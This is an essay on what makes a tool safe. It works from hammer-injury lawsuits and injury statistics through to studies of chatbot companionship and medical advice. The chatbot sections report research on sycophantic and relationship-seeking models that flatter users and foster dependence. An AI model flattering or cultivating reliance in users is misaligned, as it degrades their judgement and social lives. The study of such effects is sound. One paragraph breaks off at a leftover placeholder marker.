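# When is a tool safe? Users, misuse and dual use, from hammers to AI systems

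## What a claim that a tool is safe has to specify

Engineers, lawyers, regulators and philosophers all work on tool safety. Engineers try to design tools that injure nobody, courts decide who pays when a tool injures someone, and philosophers ask what "safe" means. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a difficult new case because companies sell AI systems for almost any purpose. People who argue about these systems often compare them to a simpler tool, usually a hammer.

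The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly said that technology is basically neutral, like a hammer, which "doesn't care" whether somebody uses it to build a house or crush a skull. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the remark second-hand as an expression of the Neutrality Thesis, the view that artefacts have no moral value and only their uses are good or bad. The mathematician Hannah Fry makes the same point with satellite navigation, which originated in nuclear missiles and now helps couriers deliver pizzas.

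Chomsky's remark is about whether a hammer is good or bad. Whether it is safe is a different question, and no answer can be right or wrong until someone specifies the case. A hammer with a sound handle is safe enough for a carpenter driving nails, apart from the occasional bruised thumb. It is not safe for a toddler who finds it on the stairs, or for a person attacked with it. It may not be safe for the hearing of someone who beats steel plate with it all day. Two people who disagree about whether "the hammer" is safe may agree about all of these cases but have different ones in mind.

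### Risk and uncertainty

A harm is damage to something worth protecting, which for most safety engineers has meant human health, property and the environment. A hazard is something about a tool or its use that could cause harm. A loose hammer head, for example, is a hazard even while it stays on the handle.

"Risk" is more slippery. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of technology, separates five technical senses of it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Lung cancer is a risk, in the sense of an unwanted event that may or may not happen. Smoking is a risk, in the sense of a cause of such events. The roughly 50% chance that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is also a risk, in the sense of a probability. Professional risk analysts usually mean a fourth thing, the expectation value, which they get by multiplying the probability of the event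 by a measure of its severity. (The fifth sense belongs to decision theory, and comes up below.)

Multiplying the chance of a harm by its severity is convenient, but it can give very different risks the same value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths both come to 0.001 expected deaths, yet many reasonable people would not treat them alike. Defining risk more loosely as the chance of a harm together with its severity leaves open how to compare them.

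Decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities, and "under uncertainty" when the chooser does not. The standard example of risk is betting at roulette, and *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) gives choosing between two dinner parties as an example of uncertainty. Almost all decisions outside a casino, including those in engineering, are closer to the dinner parties. An engineer may know from long experience how often a component fails, but not how people will behave around a new design. Drivers with better brakes, for instance, have driven faster or braked later.

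In ordinary speech, "risk" and "uncertainty" also differ in that a person can be uncertain about a danger without being at risk. Somebody who does not know whether a grass snake is poisonous is uncertain, but runs no risk of poisoning because the species has no poison.

### Absolute and relative safety

People often use "safe" to mean that no harm will happen. Hansson calls this absolute safety in the encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering*, and treats it as an ideal that engineers can approach but never reach. They can achieve relative safety, which means that harm is unlikely but still possible. The safety requirements in regulations and standards are all relative, set at different but mostly high levels. Hansson thinks this ambiguity is a common cause of misunderstanding between experts and the public. For example, a parent may think a hammer can't hurt anyone because an engineer called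 it safe, when the engineer meant that it injures very few people.

People may ordinarily use "safe" less absolutely than the parent does. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) found that, outside technical writing, people often use the word in the comparative. They take this as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading. It is fairly weak evidence, since people also say that one room is "emptier" than another, although "empty" means having nothing inside. In any case, absolute safety would be a useless test for tools, because even a hammer can injure someone.

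So the claim has to be relative, and someone has to say how low a risk is low enough. Fearnley and Habli (2025) report in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the dominant definition of safety in industry is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. They add that there is no universal standard for acceptable risk, which varies with the industry and application and depends partly on value judgements.

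The word "acceptable" adds a complication, because people accept risks for the sake of benefits. Someone on the third floor of a burning building may sensibly accept the risk of jumping, but nobody would call the jump safe. A chainsaw may also be useful enough to justify its dangers without being a safe tool. Anyone who sets a safety standard should therefore say whether it takes the tool's usefulness into account, since otherwise "safe" can come to mean "worth the risk" without anyone noticing.

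*Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (Möller, Hansson and Peterson 2006) raises a different objection to the usual definition of safety as low risk, which is that safety also depends on how well anybody knows the risk. Suppose one hammer has been on the market for thirty years, and its maker's records show that the head comes off about once in ten million hours of use. Another hammer has its head fixed on with a new glue, and after a month of tests its maker's best guess is the same rate. The estimated risks are equal, yet most buyers would call the old hammer safer, and on the paper's view they would be right. *Analysing Safety* (Möller 2005) gives the underlying reason: every evaluation of risk is an estimate, so defining safety as low risk leaves out the gaps in what the estimators know.

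The best support for this view comes from what good engineers do. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed it could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for a ship that really is unsinkable. A careful analysis puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation might be wrong.

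A sceptic can agree about the lifeboats and still hold that safety is nothing more than low risk. Suppose the analysts put the chance of sinking at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the real chance is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. If lifeboats cost a thousand million dollars per life saved on the official figure, they cost about a hundred thousand on the corrected one, which is a bargain. On this accounting ignorance is just more risk, and safety needs no extra ingredient.

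The weak point is the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is invented. Hansson, discussing the reserves of strength that engineers build into structures, finds it hard to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is itself wrong. This seems right for a new kind of tool but less convincing for an old one, because analysts can look up how often their predecessors erred. Still, the arithmetic does support a remark in Hansson (2004), *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, that for non-experts the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of the risk. Both parties to the dispute therefore need a safety claim to state what its number is based on, however low the number is.

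### Safe against what?

Even a well-founded number applies only to a particular harm. Hansson's *Safe Design* opens with the question "safe against what?" and works through it using the example of a bridge.

It is uncontroversial to hold engineers responsible if their bridge collapses. But people can come to harm at a bridge in many other ways. They climb its arches and fall, or dive off it. They throw things at the ships and cars below. Criminals use its dark and inaccessible corners, and some people kill themselves by jumping from it. Traditionally, bridge designers are not responsible for most of this. Hansson asks whether they should be, and whether safe design should also cover terrorism, slow damage to health and damage to the environment.

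The argument for a wide duty is that designers' decisions last, and that designers can often solve problems that are virtually impossible for anyone to solve later. For example, a high railing is easy to include in a design but hard to add after construction. The argument against is that nobody can predict every use and misuse of a product, and it is unfair to hold people responsible for events they could not have foreseen.

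Hansson presents the two arguments without reconciling them, but they conflict less than it seems. Under the argument from foresight, a designer isn't to blame for unforeseeable events. That doesn't limit the duty to structural strength, because people have done everything on Hansson's list on earlier bridges, and an engineer can read about it. Anyone who wants a narrow duty needs a different argument, perhaps that policing and street lighting are a city's job, or that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

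Whether a tool is safe is a separate question from whether its designer had a duty to make it safer, though disputes about responsibility tend to obscure the difference. For example, whether a bridge is safe against falls from its arches depends on how easily people can climb them. An engineer can say that the bridge will stand for a century but is not safe to climb, without admitting fault.

### The complete form of a safety claim

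The harm is one of six things that a speaker has to supply. A complete safety claim has this form:

> This tool is safe against harm H, for people P, in the hands of users U, for uses W, under conditions C, to standard S.

For a hammer, it might run as follows (the figures are only an illustration):

> This hammer is safe against broken bones and eye injuries (H) for the person hammering and anyone within three metres (P). This applies when the user is an adult who has used a hammer before (U), the work is driving and pulling ordinary nails (W), the handle is undamaged and safety glasses are worn (C). "Safe" here means fewer than one hospital visit per million hours of use, based on ten years of injury records (S).

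The full claim would be clumsy on a label. People can usually leave most of it out, because a customer in a hardware shop and the person behind the counter already agree on what hammers are for. The full claim becomes useful when people don't agree on what a tool is for, or when the tool is too new for them to have formed shared assumptions.

Changing one entry is often enough to change whether the claim is true. The claim that a hammer is safe is probably false if the users include four-year-olds, and it is false of every hammer if the uses include hitting people. This resolves much of the disagreement over Chomsky's example. The person who calls hammers safe assumes that W includes only driving nails, while the person who calls them dangerous has put no limit on W, so both are right about the claim they are making.

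P and U need separate entries because the people a tool can hurt are not always the people using it. The standard, S, consists of a level of risk and a requirement on the evidence. The evidence requirement reflects the lesson of the lifeboats, that two tools may have the same estimated risk while only one of them has the records to support it.

For AI systems, S is already a matter of dispute. The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), a research centre at Northwestern University, held a workshop in January 2023 on why the field had trouble defining safety. With an aircraft, according to CASMI_PLACEHOLDER

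CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence* says the meaning of "safe" is clear for a vehicle: it reaches its destination, keeps its passengers unharmed and does not hurt the environment. For an AI system, the white paper lists four possible meanings: the system causes no harm, does more good than harm, causes less harm than whatever it replaces, or only has the potential to cause less harm in future.

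These standards can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system. Suppose a diagnostic program harms 20 patients in every 10,000, in a clinic where the old procedure harmed 30. The program is safe compared with what it replaces, but unsafe if the standard is no harm. The last candidate is hardly a standard for a tool already in use, since a program that harmed 40 patients could meet it on a promise of improvement. Fearnley and Habli find no clear consensus, in practice or in academia, about what a safe AI system is, which is not very surprising when just one of the six entries allows such different verdicts.

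### Safe without a standard?

In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Manheim (2023) argues that nobody can call a system safe without first saying what would count as unsafe.

Manheim's argument starts from verification, the stage at which engineers check a system against its requirements. This check only makes sense if the system could fail it. For example, engineers can rate a metal rod for a certain load, time and temperature range, and then test it. The rod may pass for one application and fail for another. Manheim wrote that language models had no comparable specifications. Testers probed them for known kinds of failure, but nobody had specified what the models must not do or where people must not use them. Manheim concluded that a model is unsafe if it is released without a clear statement of what it is safe for and without verification against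 a relevant standard.

One commenter objected that if a rod meets the safety standard for some part of a car, the same car with the same rod would be exactly as safe in a world where nobody had written the standard. The commenter agreed that fitting the rod without a standard would be foolish, but said that this wouldn't make it unsafe. Another reader pointed out that people can talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, even though no explicit standard exists for bears either. This reader added that our ignorance doesn't stop some things from being safe and others from being unsafe.

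Manheim accepted the distinction and offered a narrower version, that if people cannot say in what specific ways a system might be unsafe, they cannot claim that it is safe in those ways. The rod example does not refute this version. The example works because the commenter's rod is part of a car, so an engineer already knows roughly what load it must bear and what happens if it snaps. Without the car, the rod would be just as strong, but the question of whether it is strong enough would have no answer.

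The argument does not establish the stronger conclusion that an unverified model is unsafe. Without verification, people have no grounds for calling a model safe, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The line between safe and unsafe also doesn't have to come from a standards committee. One reader observed that almost everyone would call a system unsafe if it killed 99% of life on Earth within ten years, even without a specification. Manheim replied that this is already a concrete way of being unsafe. When skilled testers try hard to provoke dangerous behaviour and fail, even informal tests give some evidence that the behaviour is hard to provoke. Manheim was mainly criticising the developer whose idea of "safe" amounts to "I haven't been convinced that it's going to fail and hurt anyone", and the argument holds against that developer.

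### Relative but not subjective

Whether a tool is safe can depend on many choices and still be a matter of fact. A three-metre ladder is long enough for a garden shed and too short for a church roof. Both statements are true whatever anybody thinks, even though whether the ladder is long enough depends on the building.

A completed safety claim, like the claim that a grass snake is harmless, is true or false regardless of what anyone believes or feels about it. If hospitals see five injuries per million hours from the hammer described above, in the uses and conditions described, then the claim about it is false, even if the maker was sincere. Similarly, a sound hammer does not become dangerous because a buyer is nervous about it.

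Choosing the entries does involve judgement. One person may accept one hospital visit per million hours, while another may want a tenth of that. They can agree on every figure in the records and still disagree about which standard to use. That disagreement is about values, and it doesn't affect whether each completed claim is true.

Möller would only partly agree. Möller argues that a strictly objective concept of safety is out of reach because every evaluation of risk is an estimate, and proposes an "intersubjective" concept instead, roughly one that rests on judgements informed people can share. The argument shows that nobody can judge a tool's safety without relying on fallible knowledge. There could still be a fact about whether the tool is safe, which was the point of the rod example.

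The evidence required under S depends partly on what is at stake. Hansson describes checking a revolver carefully, finding it empty, and saying "I know it is unloaded". If somebody then points it at Hansson's head and asks to pull the trigger, Hansson can reasonably say no, because the same check that was good enough for putting the gun away is not good enough for pulling the trigger with the gun aimed at someone.

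<!-- Editing note: delete the stray marker "CASMI_PLACEHOLDER" in the paragraph on AI standards; the correct marker follows it. -->

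## Naming the harm: safe to handle and safe to use

Someone who calls a hammer safe may mean that it is safe to handle. The head stays on and the face does not chip, so the hammer itself does not injure the person holding or operating it. Or they may mean that it is safe to use, in that what people do with it does not cause unacceptable harm to themselves or others. That depends on what they strike, how they strike it and who is nearby.

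A tool can be safe to handle but unsafe to use, or the reverse. A digital thermometer that reads two degrees low is harmless to hold, but a parent who trusts it may keep a very sick child at home. An old glass thermometer may read correctly but break in the child's mouth and spill mercury. A carpenter with a sound hammer can drive a nail into a live cable behind the plaster, and a carpenter whose hammer has a splintered handle can build a good shed but cut their palm.

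In the full form of a safety claim, "safe to handle" and "safe to use" differ mainly in H, the harm. P often differs too, because using a tool can injure bystanders. The two claims also need different evidence. A maker can learn a good deal about whether a tool is safe to handle by testing it on a bench, but to learn whether it is safe to use, the maker has to know what people do with it.

### Dunham's hammer

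*Dunham v. Vaughan & Bushnell Mfg. Co.* (1969), an Illinois Supreme Court case about a farmer's eye injury, tested where handling a tool ends and using it begins.

Benjamin Dunham was lying under a tractor, connecting it to a manure spreader by hammering a steel pin into a U-shaped coupling. He was tapping the pin with strokes of about eight inches when a chip broke off the bevelled edge of the hammer's face and hit his right eye, blinding him in that eye. The tool was a claw hammer of the maker's best grade, and he had used it for about eleven months. A jury awarded him $50,000 against the maker, Vaughan & Bushnell, and the distributor, Belknap. Both companies appealed and lost in two courts.

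The companies argued that Dunham had hit the wrong thing, and suggested that nobody should hit steel with a softer claw hammer. The pin tested at 57 on the Rockwell C scale, which measures how well a metal resists denting, and the hammer tested at 52. In effect, the companies claimed that the hammer was safe to handle and that Dunham had used it unsafely.

The judges rejected this based on the federal government's purchasing specifications. These required a hardness of 50 to 60 for carpenters' claw hammers and 50 to 57 for ball-peen hammers, the kind machinists use on metal. A ball-peen hammer could therefore meet its specification at 52, the hardness of Dunham's claw hammer. Both kinds also had to pass the same chipping test, in which the tester struck them against another hammer and a steel bar. On these figures, Dunham would have gained nothing by switching to a ball-peen hammer.

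The companies mainly argued that the hammer had no defect. Each side called a metallurgist, and neither expert could find a flaw in the forging. Dunham's expert thought the hammer's steel, a grade called 1080 with roughly 0.8% carbon, was more likely to chip than the softer 1040 grade, which has about half as much carbon. The companies' expert thought it was less likely to chip. The court did not settle this disagreement and did not need to, because both experts agreed that repeated blows deform the steel near a hammer's surface and make it harder and more brittle. This process, called work hardening, makes a used hammer more likely to chip than a new one.

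A hammer can be legally defective even if it has no manufacturing flaw. Dunham sued under strict liability, the rule that a maker pays for injuries from an unreasonably dangerous product even if nobody at the factory was careless. The dangerous condition had to exist when the hammer left the maker's control, but the court said it did not have to show itself at once. It cited an earlier case in which a brake part installed by March 1957 did not break until June 1960. The court considered a product defective if it was dangerous because it failed to perform as people could reasonably expect, given its nature and intended function.

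Nobody expects a new hammer to chip, but an old enough hammer can be expected to, and the difficult cases fall in between. The judges borrowed the example of a car part that normally lasts five years. The maker should clearly pay if the part fails after six months, but it is less clear who should pay if it fails after four years. The judges left such questions to juries. This jury could reasonably decide that a hammer sold as "best quality", and never used in a way local people would have found extraordinary, should have lasted longer than eleven months.

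The rule is fair to Dunham but gives makers little guidance, because all steel hammers harden with use and the opinion contains no figure for how long one should last. The lower appeal court had offered a better reason for treating the chip as more than ordinary wear. It observed that anyone who picks up a hammer guards against hitting a thumb but would not necessarily expect a piece of the hammer in the eye. Most buyers did not know about work hardening, but the maker was supposed to. This reason is weaker in Dunham's case, because a shop clerk testified to having replaced chipped hammers for him before.

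### Wear

Suppose the maker had promised that the hammer was safe to handle as long as the handle was undamaged. Dunham's hammer would have met that condition on the morning of the accident. Safety glasses might have saved his eye, but they would not have stopped the steel from chipping. The conditions C in a handling claim therefore have to include the tool's age or how much it has been used.

Users cannot always tell whether a tool is safe to handle. Older Illinois law on workplace injuries excused employers from liability for defects in simple tools, partly because a worker was as likely as the employer to notice them. That is reasonable for a loose head or a cracked handle, but not for work-hardened steel, which looks like any other steel.

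People may keep using a tool even when its wear is visible. In a Louisiana case summarised by CaseMine, a legal database, another Vaughan & Bushnell hammer injured the eye of Robert Chappuis, a 22-year-old sheet metal worker, during normal use. The hammer was made of good material but had several chipped edges. Two lower courts sided with the companies, but the Louisiana Supreme Court reversed them, holding that the chips made the hammer unreasonably dangerous and that makers have a duty to warn. A warning makes sense here because a chipped edge is easy to mistake for a blemish. The hammer may still drive nails as well as before, so the user sees no reason to replace it.

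### Is a chatbot safe to talk to?

Handling a chatbot means talking with it, so a chatbot is safe to handle if the conversation itself doesn't harm the person, whatever they later do with the answers. Researchers have mostly looked for two harms, loneliness and dependence.

The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some talked to a more engaging one. Within each group, some discussed personal topics, some impersonal ones, and the rest chose for themselves. The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which is roughly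 the signs of an unhealthy habit.

None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

That second result attracted a lot of attention, but it is easy to read too much into it. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants choose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely and dependent each person was at the start, but this only partly solves the problem, because someone whose relationship breaks up in the second week may be both lonelier and more talkative by the fourth. Use was also light and averaged a little over five minutes a day. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether people would have been better off without one.

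A Canadian study did include people without a chatbot. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) reports that researchers had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, which is disappointing for a product people may buy for company but is not evidence of injury. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a similar 21-day trial with 183 people, in which an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness compared with word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

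Better evidence of dependence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied a model's "relationship-seeking", meaning behaviour that invites friendship, such as humour, simulated emotion and signs of investment in the user. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. They made five versions, from cold to very warm, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one of them every weekday for four weeks.

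At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was down to 4 points. Over the month, people became sadder about conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues found what they call signals of dependency in 23% of participants, who wanted the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. Four weeks with the warm versions made no discernible difference to emotional or social health.

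Sadness at the end of a chat falls short of addiction, and the estimate of one in 23 rests on a one-sided statistical test. The estimate also compares warm chatbots with cold ones, so it doesn't measure the risk of using a chatbot rather than not using one. Still, the warmth of the model did affect people's interest in AI companionship after a month of conversations. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, it made no detectable difference a month later. As with Dunham's hammer, the problem appeared only after repeated use, though here the users changed rather than the tool. A developer who tested the model only in single conversations would have missed this.

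Talking to an AI system can also do people good. In a randomised trial of 977 students, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*) compared a 12-week programme of AI conversations with group therapy and a waiting list. The AI programme reduced anxiety more than either, and the advantage remained three months later.

These trials show some attachment and little measurable harm for the average adult over a few weeks. They are much less informative about rare harms. If heavy use seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would probably include no such user, but there would be 10,000 among a hundred million users. We can learn very little from average results about people like the young users whose deaths are the subject of lawsuits.

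### Is it safe to act on the answers?

A person can have a pleasant conversation with a chatbot and come away with the wrong idea about a headache. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford that studied this kind of harm with 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios, each describing someone with symptoms at home, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some used a large language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the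 National Health Service's.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

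So where did the models' knowledge go? Part of it never came up, because the models performed worse when the facts reached them through a patient:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The model that scored lowest on its own scored highest in conversation, though the differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that the user's first message left out important information in 16. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

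More information was lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. A relevant condition came up in roughly 69% of conversations but appeared in only about half as many final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions, only about a third of these suggestions were right, and participants were not very good at identifying the right ones. Users were not always to blame. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

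*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites the trial and argues that with current models "the deficit is not knowledge". That fits the results for naming conditions, but it fits those for choosing care less well, since these models chose wrongly more than four times in ten even when given all the facts.

The trial used models from 2024, which are long out of date, and healthy people pretending to have symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or panic and describe it worse. A newer model might ask better questions, which could matter a great deal, so the Oxford percentages may not describe today's chatbots at all. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between what a patient says and the information a model needs the "preformulation gap", and points out that doctors have always had to close it by taking a history. In one classic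 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the history alone matched the final one in 66 cases.

The lesson about testing does carry over. "Safe to use" is a claim about what happens when a person uses the model, and an exam score measures only the model. On questions from a standard medical exam, the models sometimes scored above 80% on topics where the people using them scored below 20%. Replacing the people with a language model playing the patient didn't help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. The specifications in Dunham's case called for testers to strike a hammer against a steel bar. That is a sensible way to find out whether the hammer chips, just as an exam is a sensible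 way to find out what a model knows, but neither test includes the person who will use the tool.

Whether the models were safe to use depends on the standard. If the standard is to do no worse than what people already use, the models met it for choosing care but not for naming conditions. If the standard is that most people choose the right care, neither the models nor the search engines met it. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating.

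### When the tool works by talking

People can usually tell whether a hammer injury came from handling the tool or from using it, although the two sides in Dunham's case could not agree on which kind of injury it was. A chatbot's reply is harder to sort because the user handles and uses the same words. The advice to lie down in a dark room may well have sounded calm and kind, and it was fine as conversation, but following it could have been fatal for someone with a bleed around the brain.

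How a chatbot talks also affects what people do with its answers. When the Oxford researchers asked participants to explain their choices, one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". In the steering-vector trial, people who discussed emotional topics came to rely on the model more than people who discussed politics did. Reliance included acting on the model's advice.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both advice and closeness by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots had notes on the person's earlier conversations or on a survey they had filled in, and others had no personal information. Repeated conversations changed how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, more than this personalisation did. Asking an AI for advice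 could also affect people's willingness to ask other people. This might count as harm from handling, since the conversations changed the user, or as harm from use, since the user wanted advice.

Flattery raises the same difficulty. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, using chatbots that tended to agree with whatever the user believed. After three weeks, users were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to such a chatbot as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a second report on the MIT and OpenAI trial, also describes how people's preferences about whom to talk to about personal issues shifted, even when they had not chosen to seek emotional support from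 a chatbot.

The distinction is still useful for chatbots, though it is easier to apply to AI agents, which can do damage without anybody reading their output. Researchers need different tests to find out whether a chatbot is safe to talk to and whether its answers are safe to act on, and passing one test is no evidence of passing the other. The first requires measuring people's wellbeing before and after weeks of conversation, and the second requires comparing people's decisions with the right ones. The students in the anxiety trial felt better, but that result does not show whether the advice they got was correct.

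Asking users whether they liked the chatbot is a poor substitute for both. Most people in the flattery studies preferred the flattering version because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that people liked the warmer models more but did not find them more helpful. They add that developers usually train models on ratings from single conversations, where warm models are most appealing.

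## Listing who could be hurt: the user, bystanders and everyone else

Dunham was holding the hammer that blinded him in one eye, and the lonely students in the chatbot trials were the ones using the chatbots. But the victim is often someone other than the user, since a chip of steel can hit anyone nearby and a driver's mistake can kill a passenger. A full safety claim includes these people in P, the people the tool is supposed to be safe for. Speakers easily leave P out because most of us think of the person using the tool.

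### The boy who wasn't holding the hammer

In February 1960 Michael Singer's aunt gave him a 14-ounce geologist's hammer for his birthday. The maker, Estwing, had printed "Unbreakable Tools" on the hammer's neck and guaranteed its tools to be unbreakable in all normal use. That April, Michael went looking for topaz with his father Frederick and a friend. One of the boys found a two- or three-pound lump of quartz that might have had topaz inside. Frederick knelt, put the quartz on the ground and hit it with the hammer as hard as he could. Michael, kneeling beside him, cried out, and Frederick saw a speck of blood on the boy's right eyelid. Surgeons in New York removed a foreign body from the eye the same day, but Michael lost the eye after complications.

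At trial, the two sides disputed whether the object in Michael's eye was steel or rock. The jury evidently decided it was steel, and awarded Michael $130,000 and his father about $2,000. Estwing appealed, arguing that Frederick had misused the hammer and that Michael had not used it at all. It lost in *Singer v. Walker* (1972), in which Justice Tilzer wrote the majority opinion for a New York appeal court.

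Estwing's misuse argument relied on a distinction between chipping and breaking. The company said a geologist's hammer is for chipping an edge off a rock, and that anyone who wants to split a rock of that size and hardness should use a chisel or a small sledgehammer. Tilzer found the distinction "rather subtle". Nobody had shown that the hammer came with instructions or a warning about its limits. Estwing also knew that hobbyists bought these hammers, and could not assume they would know the difference. The witnesses did not clearly support the company. One said he would use a hammer to split open a rock. Another said the tool was for giving a rock a sharp, hard blow to see what was inside, and that a chisel might be more likely to destroy the topaz. The majority concluded that the jury was entitled to call Frederick's blow normal use.

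The family's expert testified that the hammer would have been less likely to fragment with a bevelled edge. When Estwing's president said that the company did not bevel its geologist's hammers, the opposing lawyer produced a bevelled one that Estwing had made. (The chip that hit Dunham came off a bevelled edge, so a bevel is no guarantee.)

Estwing also argued that its guarantees protected only users, and that Michael was a "non-user" because his father had swung the hammer. One of Tilzer's two answers was that Michael did count as a user. He owned the hammer, he was hunting for topaz too, and his father was swinging it partly for his benefit, so in effect they were using it together. On this account, a non-user is a bystander whose only real connection to the tool is being injured by it.

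That answer would not help a stranger as it helped Michael. Another hiker who had stopped to watch and knelt in the same place would have suffered the same injury from the steel, but would have had no share in the topaz. The majority in Tilzer also held that the guarantees should extend to Michael even if he was a non-user, which covers the hiker better.

New York courts had been moving that way for a decade. Under the old rule, only someone who had a contract with the seller could sue on a guarantee. Then the courts allowed claims for a child harmed by canned food her father had bought, for a passenger killed in a plane crash, and for people who tried to rescue the user of a defective product. Shortly before the Singer decision, another New York appeal court had allowed a claim by people hurt when a defective car crossed the road and hit theirs. Tilzer accepted that a hammer is less dangerous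 than a car, but thought anyone could easily foresee that a defective hammer might hurt somebody.

Estwing's guarantee covered breakage in normal use but did not mention people. If a father believed the guarantee, he had little reason to tell his son to stand back.

### Counting hammer injuries

The main source on hammer injuries in the United States is NEISS, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, uses to estimate national injury numbers from a sample of hospital emergency departments. The 2024 summary doesn't list hammers separately. The closest group is "workshop manual tools", with an estimated 140,611 emergency visits. That estimate is based on 2,425 actual cases, and allowing for sampling error, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 116,000 to 165,000.

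| Group | Estimated emergency visits, 2024 | Visits per 100,000 people in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 140,611 | 41.8 |
| Males | 122,520 | 73.5 |
| Females | 18,013 | 10.6 |
| Ages 5 to 14 | 3,711 | 9.1 |
| Ages 25 to 64 | 91,375 | 53.0 |
| Ages 65 and over | 26,540 | 43.5 |

Suppose we call hand tools safe if they cause no more than 50 emergency visits a year per 100,000 people. They would then be safe for the population as a whole, and easily so for women and schoolchildren, but not for men. Women may have fewer injuries simply because they use hand tools less, so their lower rate doesn't show that they are better at using them.

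The verdict on a hammer's safety can change more when the count includes people attacked with one. The FBI publishes homicide figures by weapon but groups hammers with clubs and other blunt objects. That category has hundreds of killings a year. With 400 as an illustrative figure, there would be about 350 emergency visits involving hand tools for every killing with a blunt object.

If P is the person using the tool, the killings don't count, because the attacker is not the victim. If P is everyone, they do count, and the result depends on how bad a death is compared with an injury. The two totals are equal if one death is as bad as 350 emergency visits. Hospitals treated and released about 95% of the hand-tool patients, and many people would think a death far worse than 350 such visits. They would conclude that attackers do more harm with blunt objects than accidents do with hand tools, even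 though accidents are hundreds of times more common. The answer for hammers alone could differ in either direction, because both categories include more than hammers.

The summary also does not separate users from bystanders. A boy whose father's hammer throws a chip into his eye and a boy who hits his own thumb both appear as injured children.

A bigger problem is that these totals don't measure how dangerous a tool is to use, because they don't account for how long people use it. Hand tools sent about four times as many people to hospital as chainsaws did, and beds, mattresses and pillows sent about eight times as many as hand tools. But people spend a third of their lives in bed and very few hours with a chainsaw.

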